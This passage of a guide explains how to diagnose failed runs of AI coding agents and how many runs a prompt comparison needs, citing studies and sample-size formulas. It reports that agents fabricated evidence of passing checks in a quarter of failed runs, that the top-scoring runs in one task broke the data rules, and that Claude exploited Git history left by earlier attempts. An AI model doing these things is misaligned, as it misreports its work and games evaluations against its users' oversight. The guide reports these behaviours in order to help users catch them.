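A single failure may be bad luck rather than a fault in the prompt. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of the same prompt on a Django bug in which the model's first 93 tokens were identical. One run then searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and solved the problem.

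If the task is safe to repeat, the user should run the same prompt again in a clean copy before changing the prompt, because results can vary between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports three runs each on an expense-reimbursement task. Qwen scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while Doubao scored 0.10 every time, which suggests a lasting cause. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) similarly groups failures from several runs before it changes a harness. If an operation failed on a live system, the user should not repeat it as an experiment.

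The next step is to read the record, the harness's log of the agent's messages, commands and results. It helps to start at the end and ask three questions adapted from the labels in *FeatureArc*. What was the last check? Which success criteria did it cover? Did the agent stop because the check passed, or despite a failure?

The cause of a failure usually comes well before the first visible sign of trouble. For *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), human annotators reviewed 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three harnesses. The median failed run had 27 steps. The error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble came around step 16. In one run, a command to enter the project's folder failed silently at step 2. The agent built a whole website in the wrong place and saw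 an error only at step 23, when it tried to save its work to Git.

From the earliest decisive mistake, these signs suggest where to look in the prompt:

| Sign in the record | Likely gap in the prompt | Other explanations to check |
|---|---|---|
| The work is unfinished, or the agent did a different job. | Unclear goal | A time limit, a crash, or a harness that stops early |
| The agent searched for a long time or compared similar files. | Missing context | Repeated commands, or search results that never reached the model |
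| The agent finished the task but broke a rule. | Unstated constraint | A written rule that the agent ignored |
| The check passed, but the result is wrong. | Weak criterion | A check that didn't run in full, or ran before the last edit |

The experiment by Huang and colleagues supports the first three rows, and the studies of weak tests support the last. In all of these studies, the researchers started with a known gap and observed what followed. Someone diagnosing a failure has to infer the gap from the sign, which is less certain because other faults produce the same signs.

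### How reliable the signs are

**Unfinished work** can take different forms in different harnesses. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) ran the same two models in three harnesses. In Goose, agents that got stuck tended to stop rather than submit a wrong solution. In OpenHands they more often used up their turns, and in OpenCode they ran out of time.

**Long searching** is an especially weak sign. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) tested three small open models on the same 100 bug reports in six harnesses. With Qwen3-Coder, 95% of the failed runs in SWE-agent ended in a loop or an exhausted budget, compared with 32% in OpenHands. The model solved 22 of the bugs in SWE-agent and 63 in OpenHands, so missing context in the bug reports can't explain the difference. The exact shares are uncertain because the harnesses had different limits and two AI reviewers initially agreed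 on the type of failure in only 71% of runs.

An agent may break a rule even when the prompt states it. In *Failure as a Process*, 14.9% of the decisive errors came from ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement. In 10 of 312 runs of Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's flight-delay task, agents broke written rules about how to use the data.

An agent may make up the **passing check** it reports. In *Failure as a Process*, agents fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed runs, usually once the run could no longer be recovered. When a run fails despite a reported pass, the user should look for the check's output before concluding that the criterion was too weak.

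Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) examined 170 failed runs by hand in *AgentRx*, and their results give a rough idea of how often incomplete information from the user is the main cause of failure. The agent lacked information about what the user wanted in 13 of 39 failures on retail customer-service tasks, 8 of 42 on cloud incidents and none of the other 89, or 12% overall. Few of these were coding tasks and the retail agent used GPT-4o, so the share for a current coding agent could be quite different.

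*Failure as a Process* can't provide that share because it has no category for missing instructions. It does report that in 57.9% of the failures, the agent had the information it needed to avoid the decisive error but ignored, forgot or misread it.

### When the cause is the model, harness or environment

The most useful question about the earliest mistake is whether the agent had the information it needed at that moment.

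| What the record shows | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The information was not in the prompt or anywhere the agent could look. | Prompt | Add it. |
| The agent received the information and acted against it. | Model | Add a check or try a stronger model. |
| A tool request got no answer, a summary dropped an instruction, or the run hit a limit. | Harness | Change the setting or try another harness. |
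| A package, permission, network connection or enough memory was missing. | Environment | Run the failing command by hand and repair the setup. |
| The result was right, but the check rejected it. | Check | Test the check on a solution known to be correct. |

Machine resources alone can change the result. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises an Anthropic experiment in which Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores differed by 6 points between the setups with the least and most resources.

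If a capable agent fails a task on every one of many attempts, Anthropic advises suspecting the task or its check first. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found faults in the benchmark, including a check that expected "96.124991…" and rejected "96.12". The model scored 95% after repairs to the benchmark and a move to a less restrictive harness.

Adding a sentence to the prompt can sometimes help even when the prompt didn't cause the failure. One agent in *Failure as a Process* had to create a shared folder and saw the message `sudo: not found`. The `sudo` program was simply missing, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission and put the folder somewhere else. It was already running as root, the account with full rights. Adding "You are root, and `sudo` isn't installed" to the prompt would probably have prevented the mistake.

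Barke and colleagues' annotators took an average of 20 to 24 minutes to read the record of each run by hand. A model can find the relevant events faster, but it is less reliable at deciding whether the request was at fault. In the retail failures, the automated judge never correctly identified missing information from the user as the cause.

The user can therefore ask the model for evidence and make that decision themselves. *Co-Harness* (2026) lists an ambiguous prompt among the possible causes in its diagnosis instructions and requires a specific event as evidence. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) also has the model separate confirmed errors from inferred causes. A short request can combine these ideas:

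> Here are my prompt, the record of the run and the final files. Find the earliest mistake that led to the wrong result and quote the step where it happened. What information would have prevented it? Say whether that information was in my prompt, somewhere else the agent could look, or nowhere. Separate what the record confirms from what you infer.

Suppose the profile tests pass, but customers still can't remove their number in the app. The record shows that the agent tested `null` as instructed, but the app's log shows that the app sends an empty string. The criterion missed that case, so the fix is to add one line for it to the list of requests. Rewriting the whole prompt would make it hard to tell which change helped.

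### Success once and success every time

A team that will reuse a prompt many times may want to compare two versions. To do so, it needs a fixed definition of success, which should include keeping to the constraints, and it must decide how often the prompt has to work.

Two versions can have the same average success rate and still differ on both pass@k (success at least once in *k* runs) and pass^k (success in all *k*). Huang and colleagues describe such a case, shown here with three tasks and three runs of each:

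| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | At least once | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| Version B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Version A is better for bug fixes if a good test can pick out the successful attempt. Version B is easier to use safely for unattended operations, because the team can limit it to the kind of task it handles reliably. Huang and colleagues found the same trade-off between harnesses. Across the weakened prompts, Codex succeeded in at least one of three runs more often than NullClaw (36.1% against 28.1%), but in all three less often (9.7% against 12.1%).

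Anyone who keeps the best of several attempts should first reject those that broke a rule. In the flight-delay task, ten runs broke the data rules, including the seven with the highest scores.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the old version of a prompt succeeds in 48% of runs and the new one in 56%. A common standard is a 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. The approximate number of independent runs per version is

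*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.842 from the power. Here that gives 7.85 × (0.2496 + 0.2464) / 0.0064, or about 610 runs of each version. The number falls quickly as the difference grows:

| Success rates | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 48% and 56% | about 610 |
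| 50% and 60% | about 385 |
| 50% and 70% | about 90 |
| 50% and 80% | about 36 |
| 50% and 90% | about 17 |

A handful of runs can therefore reveal only a very large effect. If two versions have success rates of 48% and 56% and each is run five times, the worse one succeeds more often in 28% of such comparisons, and the two tie in another 24%.

Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce the number. Some tasks are easy and some are nearly impossible whatever the wording, and pairing stops those differences from obscuring the effect of the prompt. Let *b* be the share of tasks that only the new version solves and *c* the share that only the old one solves. With one run of each version per task, the number of tasks needed is roughly

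*n* = 7.85 × [*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²] / (*b* − *c*)².

If 14% of tasks are solved only by the new version and 6% only by the old one, the difference is still 8 points, but about 240 tasks are enough. If one version's success on a task were unrelated to the other's, the versions would disagree on about half of the tasks and the formula would again give about 610.

The saving is realistic. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents solved 34.4% of 500 tasks on average. If every task had been equally hard, its scores would have had a standard deviation of about 2.1 points from run to run. The actual figure was 1.5, which is about half the variance, so about half as many runs are needed. A stronger agent that solved 63.5% had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, or about a quarter of the variance expected for equally hard tasks. These estimates apply to repeated use of the same 500 tasks. If a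 new wording helps some kinds of task and hurts others, a team needs to test it on more tasks to know how well it will work on new ones.

Some newer models also vary less between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026) ran its full set of 32 web applications three times. The overall grade had a standard deviation of 0.004 for Claude Fable 5, compared with about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, though three runs give only a coarse estimate.

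Few teams have 240 suitable tasks. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 drawn from real failures, because early changes often have large effects. If a team runs both versions of a prompt on the same 30 tasks and the results differ on 30% of them, it can reliably detect a difference of about 25 percentage points. If the result is less clear than that, keeping the shorter prompt is reasonable.

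The team should choose the tasks and the number of runs before looking at any results, and keep the model, harness and time limits the same. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against picking the best run after seeing the results, which can make chance look like an improvement. Each run also needs a clean environment. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the Git history left by earlier attempts.

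Rehearsals can miss rare violations. If an agent given a rollback prompt breaks no rules in 20 rehearsals on a disposable cluster, its true violation rate could still be as high as 14%, because an agent with that rate would complete 20 runs without a violation about 5% of the time.
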